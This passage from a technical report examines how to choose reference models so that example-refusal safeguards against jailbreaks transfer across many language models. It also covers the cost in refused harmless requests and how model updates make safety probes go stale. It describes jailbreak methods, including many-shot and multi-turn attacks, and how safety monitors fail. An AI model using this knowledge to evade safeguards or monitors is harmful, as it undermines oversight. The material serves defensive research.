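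Choosing λ means deciding how bad a successful attack is compared with an unhelpful refusal. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 requests to target 1 include 100 attacks. The safeguard stops 40 of those and blocks 9,990 harmless requests, or about 250 for every attack stopped. With λ = 1, one successful attack counts as much as 999 refused harmless requests. That weight may be too low for instructions to make a weapon and far too high for a rude joke, so a defender may want a different λ for each category of harm.

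### When an extra reference does harm

Adding a reference can reduce protection under the nearest-reference rule. Suppose the defender adds a third reference, C, whose answers are very similar to target 2's. Target 2 switches from A's safeguard to C's, which lowers its ASR by 0.20 instead of 0.35. If the other targets keep their safeguards, coverage drops to (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.3125.

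This happens because distance only predicts transfer. The alternative is to test every reference's safeguard on every target and give each target the safeguard that produces the largest measured fall. Target 2 would then keep A's safeguard, and C would do no harm.

Such testing takes more queries. For 82 models, three of them references, testing only the safeguard that each of the 79 targets is due to receive takes 43,450 queries, at 550 attacks per target. Testing all three safeguards on every target takes 130,350. A compromise is to test the safeguards from the two nearest references on each target, which takes 86,900 queries and would have caught the mistake with C as long as A was the second nearest.

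Picking the best measured result also makes coverage look better than it is. With 550 attacks per target and an ASR near 0.5, chance alone typically shifts the measured ASR by about 0.02. If three safeguards are equally good on a target, picking the one with the lowest measured ASR will usually overstate the fall in ASR. The defender can avoid this bias by choosing the safeguards with one set of attacks and calculating coverage with another.

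### Choosing by distance or by benefit

Before any safeguards exist, the defender must choose references based only on the distances between models. There are two common ways to do this.

The k-medoids method chooses k references that minimize the total distance from the models to their nearest references. *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* (Schubert and Rousseeuw, 2020) defines a medoid as the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the others. Because each medoid is an actual model, the defender can run it and develop a safeguard on it. The better-known k-means method instead uses the average position of each group, where there may be no model.

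The k-centre method minimises the distance from the most remote model to its nearest reference. Suppose five models lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10, and the defender wants one reference:

| Reference | Total distance to the others | Distance to the farthest model |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 0 | 19 | 10 |
| Model at 1 | 16 | 9 |
| Model at 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Model at 6 | 19 | 6 |
| Model at 10 | 31 | 10 |

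k-medoids picks the model at 2, which is close to most of the population, while k-centre picks the model at 6, which leaves no model more than 6 units away. k-medoids therefore corresponds to average coverage and k-centre to the worst-protected target. The drawback of k-centre is that one unusual model can determine the choice, even if that model hardly needs protection.

Helm and colleagues used k-medoids to approximate the set with the best coverage. It would be exact under the simple model of transfer suggested earlier (strength plus ease of protection minus distance) if all the safeguards were equally strong. The targets' total ease of protection is the same whichever references the defender chooses, so the choice would affect only the total distance, which k-medoids minimises. But if some safeguards are much stronger than others, k-medoids may choose a central model with a weak safeguard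 over an outlying model with a strong one. To match use-weighted coverage, each model's distance must also be multiplied by its share of use.

Facility location works directly with benefits. Its name comes from the problem of deciding where to open warehouses or shops so that customers gain the most. For references, the benefit is the fall in ASR, and the method chooses the set R that maximises

f(R) = Σ (largest fall that any safeguard from R gives target t),

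with the sum taken over all targets. Dividing by the number of targets gives average coverage when every target receives the safeguard with the best result. A safeguard from an outlying model can win if it works well everywhere.

Facility location needs a safeguard from every candidate, and using references is supposed to avoid that work. The method is therefore more useful when a defender already has ten or twenty safeguards and wants to keep only a few. It could also use predicted benefits, but then the quality of the choice would depend on the accuracy of the predictions.

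The calculations are rarely a problem. There are only 66 ways to choose two references from Tern's twelve assistants, and 88,560 ways to choose three from 82 models, so a computer can try them all. But there are more than two trillion ways to choose ten from 82, so the defender needs a shortcut. Schubert and Rousseeuw note that k-medoids is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

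The standard heuristic for k-medoids starts with the model that has the smallest total distance to the rest, then repeatedly adds the model that lowers the total distance most. Once it has k references, it tries swapping each one with each model outside the set, makes the best swap, and repeats until no swap lowers the total. The result may not be the best set, because improving it could require changing two references at once. Other efficient methods can guarantee a total distance at most slightly more than twice the minimum, according to *An Improved Greedy Approximation for (Metric) k-Means* (2026).

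For k-centre, a defender can start with any model and keep adding the one farthest from the references chosen so far, until there are k. *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers* (2026) repeats a 1985 proof that this leaves no model more than twice as far from its nearest reference as the best choice of k references would require. Suppose the model farthest from the k chosen references is at distance r from the nearest one. Then those references and that model are k + 1 models, all at least r apart. With any other k references, two of these models would share a nearest reference, and at least one of the two would be r/2 or more away from it.

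That last step assumes that going from one model to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Unlike distances on a map, measured transfers may not satisfy this condition, because a safeguard can work well from A to B and from B to C but fail from A to C.

### What greedy selection guarantees

A greedy method for facility location starts with no references and repeatedly adds the one that raises coverage most. When each target receives the safeguard that works best on it, coverage has diminishing returns, meaning that a reference adds no more coverage to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. The method has a performance guarantee because of this property.

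To see why, suppose the best safeguard so far lowers a target's ASR by m and a new one would lower it by w. The new safeguard adds w − m if w is larger than m, and nothing otherwise. Adding references to the set either raises m or leaves it unchanged, so the new safeguard's gain either shrinks or stays the same. This holds for every target, so it also holds for the average, whether or not targets are weighted by use. In the example, B adds 0.225 to an empty set but only 0.125 to a set that contains A. Mathematicians call functions with diminishing returns submodular.

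The argument requires that no safeguard raise the ASR on any target. Suppose A's safeguard raises the ASR on some target by 0.10 and B's raises it by 0.05. Adding B to an empty set raises the ASR by 0.05, but adding B to a set containing only A lowers it by 0.05, so the return from adding B has grown. The defender can restore the condition by leaving a target without a safeguard when every available one would raise its ASR. The defender needs the same option for net protection, which is negative more often.

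Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, give the proof of the guarantee. Let OPT be the best coverage that any k references can achieve. Adding all k of those references to the current set would raise coverage to at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least the whole gap between current coverage and OPT, so at least one of them closes 1/k of the gap or more. The greedy method adds the reference with the largest gain, so it does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT, which gives

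greedy coverage ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ) × OPT ≥ (1 − 1/e) × OPT ≈ 0.63 × OPT.

The guarantee is 75% of the best coverage for two references and 70% for three, and it approaches 63% as the number grows. According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no efficient method can guarantee a better fraction for every submodular function unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

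Suppose the candidates are A, B and a reference D, whose safeguard lowers the ASR of every target by 0.24. The greedy method picks D first, because its coverage of 0.24 is higher than the 0.225 that the better of A and B achieves alone. It then adds A, for coverage of (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.24 + 0.24) / 4 = 0.3075. The best pair is still A and B, with 0.35, so the greedy pair achieves 88% of the best coverage. It falls short because D is the best single reference but isn't in the best pair. For a defender who develops safeguards one at a time and doesn't know how many the budget will allow, this loss may be acceptable, since the greedy set is reasonably good at every size.

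The greedy method has a stronger guarantee when every safeguard gives every target some protection. *A New Approximation Guarantee for Monotone Submodular Function Maximization via Discrete Convexity* (2017) splits each customer's benefit into the minimum that any facility gives and the rest, which depends on the choice of facilities. With A, B and D as candidates, the minimum falls for the four targets are 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which average 0.10. Any single reference achieves at least this average, so only the other 0.25 of the best coverage, 0.35, depends on the choice. The greedy method gets at least 75% of that 0.25, for a guaranteed total of 0.2875. Applying the 75% to the full 0.35 would guarantee only 0.2625.

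### Where the guarantee fails

The greedy guarantee does not extend to the worst-protected target. In a simplified version of an example by Krause and colleagues, one safeguard lowers the first of two targets' ASRs by 0.40 and doesn't change the second, another does the reverse, and a third lowers both by 0.01. A greedy method that maximises the smallest fall picks the third safeguard first, because each of the others alone leaves one target's ASR unchanged. Adding either of the others then leaves the smallest fall at 0.01, although the first two together would make it 0.40. Krause and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any fraction of the best result with the same number of references.

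Allowing a somewhat larger set avoids this problem. The defender picks a target level of protection, counts any larger fall as equal to that level, and adds references greedily until the average reaches the level, which happens only when every target has reached it. The defender then tries higher or lower levels until the set is about the right size. With a level of 0.30 and candidates A, B and D, this method picks D first and ends up with all three, although A and B alone would have been enough. In the worst case, the number of extra references needed grows with the logarithm of the total benefit, but in the paper's experiments on placing rainfall sensors, the method worked well without any extra. In those experiments, choosing sensors for the worst location also gave an average result comparable to choosing them for the average.

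The guarantee for average coverage fails under the nearest-reference rule for two reasons. First, adding a reference can lower coverage, as adding C did in the example. Second, a reference can add more coverage after another has been added. Suppose a further reference, E, is nearer to target 2 than A is but not as near as C, and its safeguard lowers that target's ASR by only 0.05. Adding C to a set that contains A but not E lowers target 2's protection from 0.35 to 0.20, while adding it to a set that contains both raises that protection from 0.05 to 0.20.

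Shops face the same problem when they decide what to stock, because each customer buys the product they like most, even if another would earn the shop more. *The Approximability of Assortment Optimization under Ranking Preferences* (Aouad, Farias and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible revenue for every set of customers. Guarantees are possible but weak when customers consider few products. The paper's method guarantees about 12% of the best revenue if nobody considers more than three.

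Under the nearest-reference rule, targets correspond to customers and references to products, with the references ranked by their distance from each target. The proof allows customers to have any preferences, whereas distances on a map limit which rankings can occur, so real populations of models may well be easier. A greedy choice may also do well in practice without a guarantee. But a defender who uses the nearest-reference rule has to measure whether each new reference raises coverage.

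## Choosing the references: a test on 82 models

A defender who relies on distances assumes that the nearest reference's safeguard will be among the best for the target. Helm and colleagues tested this on 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from a Llama model with one billion weights to commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared the nearest reference's safeguard with safeguards from other references, then asked how many references the population needed.

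### The set-up

The safeguards were example refusals placed before the user's message. To make the 220 candidates, Helm and colleagues took 20 requests from each of 11 categories of harm and paired each request with a real refusal from one of five models with low attack success rates (ASRs). Claude 3 Haiku supplied 100 of the refusals. It often explains why it is declining, which they consider a good style for an example. They used none from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted every attack, because it mostly returned brief content-filter messages.

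The researchers developed safeguards on 23 references. Thirteen were medoids, chosen by running k-medoids for every number of references from one to ten and keeping each model that appeared in any solution. They drew the other ten at random, for comparison. On each reference, they kept the candidate safeguard with the lowest ASR according to the keyword judge. They used the language model judge only afterwards, to grade the targets' answers.

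Each safeguard was then tested on 30 randomly chosen targets with 550 attacks, 50 from each category. Each attack was the final message of a longer jailbreak conversation, sent without the earlier messages, so the test does not cover attackers who gradually overcome a model's refusals over several turns. Thirty of the 550 attacks were also among the 99 used in development, but excluding them changed none of the comparisons.

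The analysis covers the 51 targets that received safeguards from at least three references. It omits results where the keyword judge's ASR fell from above 0.3 to exactly zero, because such a drop suggested that the provider's own filter was blocking the requests.

### The nearest reference against the alternatives

For each target, Helm and colleagues compared the safeguard of the nearest reference with that of a random reference and, where one existed, a random reference from the same provider. Only 30 targets had a reference from their own provider.

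| | Keyword judge | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ASR, nearest reference (30 targets) | 0.327 | 0.221 |
| Fall in ASR, same-provider reference (30 targets) | 0.286 | 0.212 |
| Advantage of nearest over same provider | 0.041 | 0.009 |
| Advantage of nearest over a random reference (51 targets) | 0.038 | 0.014 |

The nearest reference did better under both judges, but its advantage was much smaller when a language model did the grading. Helm and colleagues calculate that the keyword judge's advantage of 0.041 would stop about 8,800 more attacks if all 82 models faced all 2,622 attacks in their collection. The model judge's 0.009 would mean about 1,900. The gap may be partly because the keyword judge was also used to pick the safeguards, which would favour examples that teach a model to refuse in stock phrases.

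Under the keyword judge, the nearest reference did better than the same-provider one on 14 of the 30 targets, worse on 8 and equally well on 8. The average margin was 0.098 where it did better and only 0.017 where it did worse, so a defender who uses the map to choose references seldom loses much.

Under the keyword judge, a reference from the target's own provider did no better than a random reference, and a random reference did no better than an example picked blindly from the 220 candidates. Finding a reference's best refusal therefore gave the targets no measurable benefit unless the defender also matched targets to references by distance. Under the model judge, however, the optimised refusals beat the blindly picked ones by a small margin (p = 0.02).

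### How much depends on the map

Helm and colleagues tested whether protection falls with distance by sorting the pairs of reference and target into ten groups by distance and averaging the fall in ASR within each group. The rank correlation between distance and protection was −0.88 under the keyword judge and −0.82 under the model judge. Because these correlations use group averages, they do not reflect how much protection varies within a group. A safeguard may work very well on one target and fail on another in the same group, so Tern cannot use these figures to judge how far to trust the map for a particular assistant.

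Those correlations use the full distances between models' answers. On a two-dimensional map, the correlation under the keyword judge was −0.44, which could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Yet this map was the best at picking a reference. The next table shows the advantage of the nearest reference over a same-provider one for each version of the distance. The p-value in brackets is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the two rules were equally good.

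| Distance used | Keyword judge | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Map with 1 dimension | 0.023 (0.032) | 0.004 (0.28) |
| 2 dimensions | 0.041 (0.005) | 0.015 (0.002) |
| 3 dimensions | 0.032 (0.007) | 0.010 (0.017) |
| 4 dimensions | 0.025 (0.042) | 0.007 (0.069) |
| 8 dimensions | 0.020 (0.068) | 0.007 (0.096) |
| 16 dimensions | 0.022 (0.058) | 0.007 (0.13) |
| Full distances, no map | 0.026 (0.033) | 0.009 (0.036) |

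Helm and colleagues chose among these by cross-validation. For each target, they used the version that had given the most protection on the other 50 targets, which sensibly kept any target from influencing its own result. But any two of these choices rest on almost the same data, and under the keyword judge all 51 choices were the two-dimensional version, so the reported advantage of 0.041 is in effect the best of seven results.

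A defender would have to fix the number of dimensions before seeing results from any target. When Helm and colleagues tuned it on the references instead, they got eight dimensions. With eight, the advantage is 0.020 or 0.007, and neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level. There is still some case for two dimensions, because a standard rule that looks only at how much each further dimension adds to the map also picks two, and it needs no transfer results.

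The advantage over a random reference is better supported, since it held in all seven versions under both judges. The advantage over a same-provider reference is probably real but may be about half the headline figure.

### Whether three references are enough

Helm and colleagues also measured how coverage grows with the number of references. They used the 15 targets that had received all 23 safeguards, so that every set of references was tested on the same targets. A single medoid did not clearly beat an unoptimised example, but two or more did. Sets of two to five medoids also beat random sets of the same size. With three medoids, ASR fell by an average of 0.258 under the keyword judge and 0.149 under the model judge. When each target could use the nearest of all 23 references, the falls were 0.276 and 0.150, so three references provided 93% and 99% of that protection.

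Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because almost any reference gives most of the protection. On the 30 targets in the earlier comparison, a same-provider reference, which was no better than a random one, achieved 87% of the nearest reference's fall under the keyword judge and 96% under the model judge. A better measure is the share of the nearest reference's advantage over a random one that the medoids achieve. Suppose the nearest of the 23 beat a random reference by 0.038 on these 15 targets, as it did on the 51. A random reference would then have scored 0.238, and three medoids would have achieved 0.020 of the possible 0.038 gain, or about half. The same calculation with the model judge gives over 90%, but the possible gain is only 0.014.

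As further evidence for three, Helm and colleagues point out that the models fall into three clusters. They grouped the models by distance and judged each grouping by its silhouette score. For one model, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A model that is 3 units from its own cluster and 4 from the nearest other cluster scores (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25. The average over all 82 models was 0.250 with three clusters, the highest of any number tried, compared with 0.242 with four or five and 0.231 with two. By a common rule of thumb, a score above 0.5 indicates reasonable structure, and a score just above 0.25 indicates weak structure.

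The clusters also differ greatly in size. One contains 67 models from most of the providers. Another has 12, many of them reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini and several from Qwen and NVIDIA. The last has only three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-5 and Inflection 3 Productivity), which all had low ASRs. A reference for those three would protect models that hardly need it. K-medoids also doesn't necessarily put one reference in each cluster. It minimises total distance, so it may do better with two references in the cluster of 67. It could well be a coincidence that the curve flattens at three references and the silhouette peaks at three clusters.

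Fifteen targets are too few to reveal much about the smaller clusters. If they were spread in proportion to the population, about twelve would come from the largest cluster, two from the next and perhaps one from the last. The curve supports the claim that three references gave nearly the same average protection as 23 for models like most of these. But three may not be enough for a defender who needs a minimum level of protection on every model, or whose population is more varied.

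### One refusal for every model

The simplest alternative to choosing references is to give every model the same refusal. The 23 references had 17 different refusals among them, and Helm and colleagues worked out how well each refusal would have done if all 15 targets had received it.

| Safeguard given to each target | Fall in ASR, keyword judge | Fall in ASR, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best single refusal | 0.282 | 0.150 |
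| Refusal of the nearest of 23 references | 0.276 | 0.150 |
| Refusal of the nearest of 3 references | 0.258 | 0.149 |

Using the same refusal for every target did as well as matching each target to its nearest reference, or slightly better. Consistent with this, a single candidate from the economic exploitation category was the best choice for about 40% of targets. Helm and colleagues conclude that the quality of the candidates limits protection more than the choice of reference does.

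But nobody could have known which refusal was best without trying them all on the targets. The nearest-reference rule beat the other 16 refusals, so a defender who picked one of the 17 at random would very likely have done worse. With 550 attacks on each of 15 targets, chance alone typically shifts an average by about 0.005, and the highest of 17 such averages is probably due partly to luck, so a lead of 0.006 means little.

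A fairer baseline would use only what the defender knows in advance. A defender with three references has already tried all 220 candidate refusals on each of them, and can pick the one with the lowest average ASR across the three without further testing, much as Bakker and Louizos did with probes. Helm and colleagues compare against the best refusal in hindsight and against random ones, so it is unclear whether this rule would perform as well as the map.

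If the refusal that works best on average across a few randomly chosen references did as well as the nearest reference's refusal, a defender could skip collecting answers for the map, which takes about two-thirds of the query budget when there are three references.

### One model under 100 system prompts

Some of Tern's assistants differ only in their system prompts, so it matters whether the method also works for them. Helm and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, which they picked because its ASR was closest to the median. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 100 system prompts of the sort companies use, including safety guidelines, personas, format limits and industry-specific instructions. The researchers developed safeguards on 21 of these configurations and tested them on 55 others.

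Safeguards from other configurations beat random examples on 91% of the targets. The nearest configuration's safeguard lowered the ASR by 0.010 more than a random configuration's, about a quarter of the advantage from choosing the nearest model when the models differed and the judge was the same. Choosing the nearest configuration helped little because the configurations agreed so closely; the same refusal had been selected as best for ten of the 21.

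In this replication, unlike in the main experiment, the researchers developed and tested the safeguards on the same 99 attacks. A refusal that happened to suit those attacks on one configuration would probably also suit them on another configuration of the same model, so the comparison with random examples is likely to be too favourable. The comparison between near and random configurations is less affected, because both had the same advantage.

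For Tern, the result suggests spreading its two references over different underlying models rather than over different system prompts on one model. This is a guess from one small model, and the wording of a system prompt can matter in ways this experiment was not designed to find. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that adding examples made system prompts 2.0% more effective on average when they assign the model a safe role, and 6.6% less effective when they spell out a safety task. The paper suggests that examples reinforce a role but distract from instructions. If a clinic's system prompt contains a carefully written list of safety instructions, adding an example refusal might weaken them.

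### The price in harmless requests

An example refusal also makes models refuse things they should answer. Helm and colleagues gave the references 100 harmless prompts, with and without the safeguard developed on each. The share answered dropped from 73% to 41% according to the keyword judge, and from 68% to 47% according to the model judge. These prompts resembled the harmful ones, so the drop might be smaller for everyday requests.

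On 11 of the references, they measured the fall in ASR on attacks not used in development, then subtracted this loss. With λ = 1, the net protection was +0.02 under the keyword judge and −0.02 under the model judge. Attacks are rare in most services, so a safeguard that lowers both rates by about the same amount refuses far more harmless requests than attacks, and few companies would accept that for ordinary customers.

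A safeguard with a net benefit of zero can still be selective in what it refuses. A program that refused at random would have to refuse 44% of all requests to bring harmless answers down from 73% to 41%. Starting from this population's average ASR of 0.51, it would lower the ASR by only 0.22. The example refusals lowered it by about 0.34, if those 11 references lost as many harmless answers as the average. They do help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though not nearly well enough.

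Refusing harmless requests is a flaw of the safeguard more than of the method for choosing references. Targets refused these requests about equally often whether their safeguard came from the nearest reference, a same-provider reference or a random one, so the map neither caused nor reduced the problem.

The more likely cause is the way the researchers chose refusals. For each reference, they kept the candidate with the lowest ASR and ignored harmless requests, so they would have chosen a candidate that made the model refuse everything. A defender could instead test every candidate on 99 harmless prompts as well and keep the one with the best net protection. That would double the queries per reference without changing the map or the choice of medoids.

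Helm and colleagues describe the drop in harmless requests answered as a property of this family of safeguards. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, offer an explanation. They distinguish safeguards that make a model more likely to refuse any request, which they call a safety shift, from those that widen the gap between how it treats harmful and harmless requests. Reminders in the prompt, including example refusals, mostly made models more likely to refuse any request, while rewriting the user's request mostly widened the gap. But the drop from adding examples was small in their tests, which mainly used models that also read images. On one 13B model, an example raised the share of harmful requests refused from 30% to 52% and lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 96% to 92%.

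An example refusal can have even smaller side effects. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed one fixed example after the user's request instead of before it. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.0% without the example and 9.2% with it. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 19.7%. The heavy losses in the experiment on 82 models may therefore come from the particular refusals, their position or the test prompts, and a defender could change the first two.

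### Evidence from other safeguards

No other group seems to have repeated the experiment, and an exact repeat is no longer possible because providers have withdrawn some of the models. Related work bears on when choosing references is useful. It helps only when different models need different safeguards and distance indicates which safeguard a model needs.

Chen and colleagues tested a safeguard that comes close to requiring no choice of reference models. They gave every model the same example refusal and tested it against many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with invented conversations where an assistant answers harmful questions. With 32 such conversations, the ASR on one standard set of harmful requests fell from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not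 develop any part of the safeguard on these models or measure distances between models.

The example's effect depended almost entirely on its position. On Llama, the same example left the ASR at 58.0% at the start of the prompt and at 42.5% in the middle of the invented conversations. An attack that works by filling the prompt may be unusually sensitive to whatever comes last, so moving the example could help less against single messages like those in the experiment on 82 models. It would still be easy to test, and it might improve protection by far more than the 0.01 to 0.04 gained by picking the nearest reference.

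The effect of other safeguards may depend more on the model. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested four simple safeguards on two models with 20 attacks. An instruction in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests, however they are framed, lowered the ASR by 40 points on both models. Having the model paraphrase each request before answering it cut the ASR from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Mistral 7B the ASR rose from 50% to 60%.

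That contrast would make the choice of references valuable, but the evidence for it is thin. On Mistral, successful attacks rose only from 10 to 12 out of 20. The Llama figures are doubtful because the keyword judge recognised refusals only if they contained straight apostrophes, so it scored refusals with curly ones as successful attacks. This error accounted for at least 80 of the study's 472 supposed successes, 49 of them on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the attacks that paraphrasing appeared to stop on Llama may therefore have failed even without it.

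Research in a neighbouring field has tested whether detectors do worse on more distant targets. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trains detectors to spot the accounts of one covert influence campaign, then applies them to another. The distance between two campaigns was measured using models that imitate their accounts, and reflected what the accounts post and when. Over 18 pairs of training and test data, detectors did worse on more distant campaigns. The rank correlation was −0.58 between distance and F1, a score that combines the share of campaign accounts caught with the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign.

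But the campaign closest to the one run by Russia's Internet Research Agency was the one the detector missed most after ordinary training. Training the detector against simulated accounts that adapt to it raised the share caught by 31 percentage points. Distance was a fair guide on average but was wrong about the closest campaign, where a defender would be most inclined to skip the check. Tern should therefore test a borrowed safeguard even on the assistant that most resembles the reference.

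## What model updates do to a safeguard already in place

Suppose Tern tests its safeguards on all twelve assistants in June and finds that each assistant has one that works. Those results may be out of date by December, because deployed systems drift in four ways and attackers change their methods.

### Four kinds of drift

Providers replace a model's weights, often without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the model behind the name deepseek-chat, available since May 2024, went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

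The setup around the weights also changes, including the system prompt, the provider's own filters, and the software and hardware that run the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the prompt and weights stayed the same, but faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025. At the worst point, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

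Membership of the population changes when a company adopts a model or a provider retires one. The retirement date can depend on where the company gets the model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

When the share of use each model gets changes, the weights in the coverage score change, but each safeguard transfers as well as before. In the earlier example with four targets, moving 70% of use to target 4 lowered coverage from 0.35 to 0.32. New customers may also send new kinds of harmless requests, which a safeguard may block more often.

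New attacks on an unchanged system can also raise ASR, so Tern would rerun its old attacks on the shop assistant. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) likewise kept the prompts fixed and replaced the model. They contrast this with work by Luo and colleagues, who changed the inputs.

The best measurements of how an update affects a safeguard concern new weights and probes. They apply to Tern's example refusals only by analogy, because an example refusal doesn't depend on internal coordinates or a threshold.

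### When a frozen probe goes stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. Some updates were quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory to run. The others were LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. A developer can keep the extra weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA is LoRA fine-tuning on a quantised model.

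The probes' four tasks were to recognise harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and any AUROC below 0.70 after the update as a failure.

| Update | Updated models | Test cases | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
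| Quantisation | 7 | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 6 | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 6 | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 2 | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 2,520 test cases come from only 21 updated models, each tested with four tasks, six layers and five versions of every probe, so they provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would. Merging made almost no difference to which probes failed, so the fine-tuning results rest on only eight separate fine-tunes. The gap between 2% and 43% is much too wide to be due to chance, but other models and training data could give quite different percentages.

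How often probes had large drops depended heavily on the task. Probes for personal information had them in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information, which may have disturbed the signal the privacy probes rely on. These probes also started with a median AUROC of only 0.848, so a smaller drop was enough for them to count as failures.

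The updated models' activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on these activations, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had moved the signal to a direction that the old probes did not measure.

A probe can still work after an update moderately rotates the direction from safe to unsafe prompts. If the update rotates that direction by an angle θ and changes nothing else, the old probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the two groups, which is 87% at 30°. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports rotations of 17° to 35° between four base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) and their successors. The successors were the developers' own chat versions and versions trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model,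 DeepSeek-R1. On the main test set, the old probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

The two studies agree where they overlap, although this result seems to contradict Duan's. Tsatsos trained and tested the probes on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe lookalikes. Duan used the same set for the task that had large drops in only 8% of cases, so Tsatsos may have picked the kind of probe that survives best. The probes were also crude, flagging 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful in another test set. A probe that partly responds to alarming words may survive an update for that reason.

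The stage of training also matters. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's preferences or other rewards. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission, *Fighting the drift*, that applied frozen probes across these stages in two models. Most of the gap between the frozen probes and newly trained ones appeared during supervised fine-tuning. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a probe unrelated to safety. Its accuracy on OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

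These large changes do not destroy the signal. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes that detect whether a statement is true made fewer errors on every post-trained version of OLMo 3 than on its base model, regardless of the number of labelled examples. A defender who trains a probe on a chat model has probably avoided the most disruptive stage, though later fine-tuning can still spoil the probe.

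### Predicting failures and realigning activations

Rechecking every probe after every update takes labelled data and time. Duan therefore tried to predict the change in AUROC from information available before testing the updated model, such as the task, the layer, the type of update and how cleanly the probe separated its training examples. Duan compared these predictions with simple averages of past cases of the same kind.

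The rank correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.72 for a type of update left out of the training data, against 0.58 for the best average. For a model left out of the training data, it was 0.67 against 0.64, which is hardly a gain. A defender who relies on reference models needs this second kind of prediction, but the data covered only two models, so the predictor had only one to learn from each time. In Duan's data, a defender with time to recheck 30% of cases would have found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than with simpler ways of choosing which cases to recheck.

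Realignment repairs a stale probe by mapping the new model's activations into the old model's activation space. The defender fits this map using the same unlabeled prompts run through both versions, as when translating a steering vector, then applies the old probe to the mapped activations.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cases. The probe had lost too little to need repair in 105 cases, and realignment repaired it in all the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would have counted as repaired at 0.85. Probes typically recovered much more than the standard required. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the recovery depended on a real correspondence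 between the two model versions.

Realignment requires activations from both versions, so the defender must have kept the old model or its recorded activations. A defender who can run the anchors through the new version can use anchored probes instead. In tests by Bakker and Louizos, these degraded less than ordinary probes after fine-tuning.

### Good ranking, wrong threshold

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones. A probe used as an alarm also needs a threshold, and its operating point is the share of benign prompts and the share of harmful prompts that it flags at that threshold. A model update can change the operating point a lot while barely changing the ranking.

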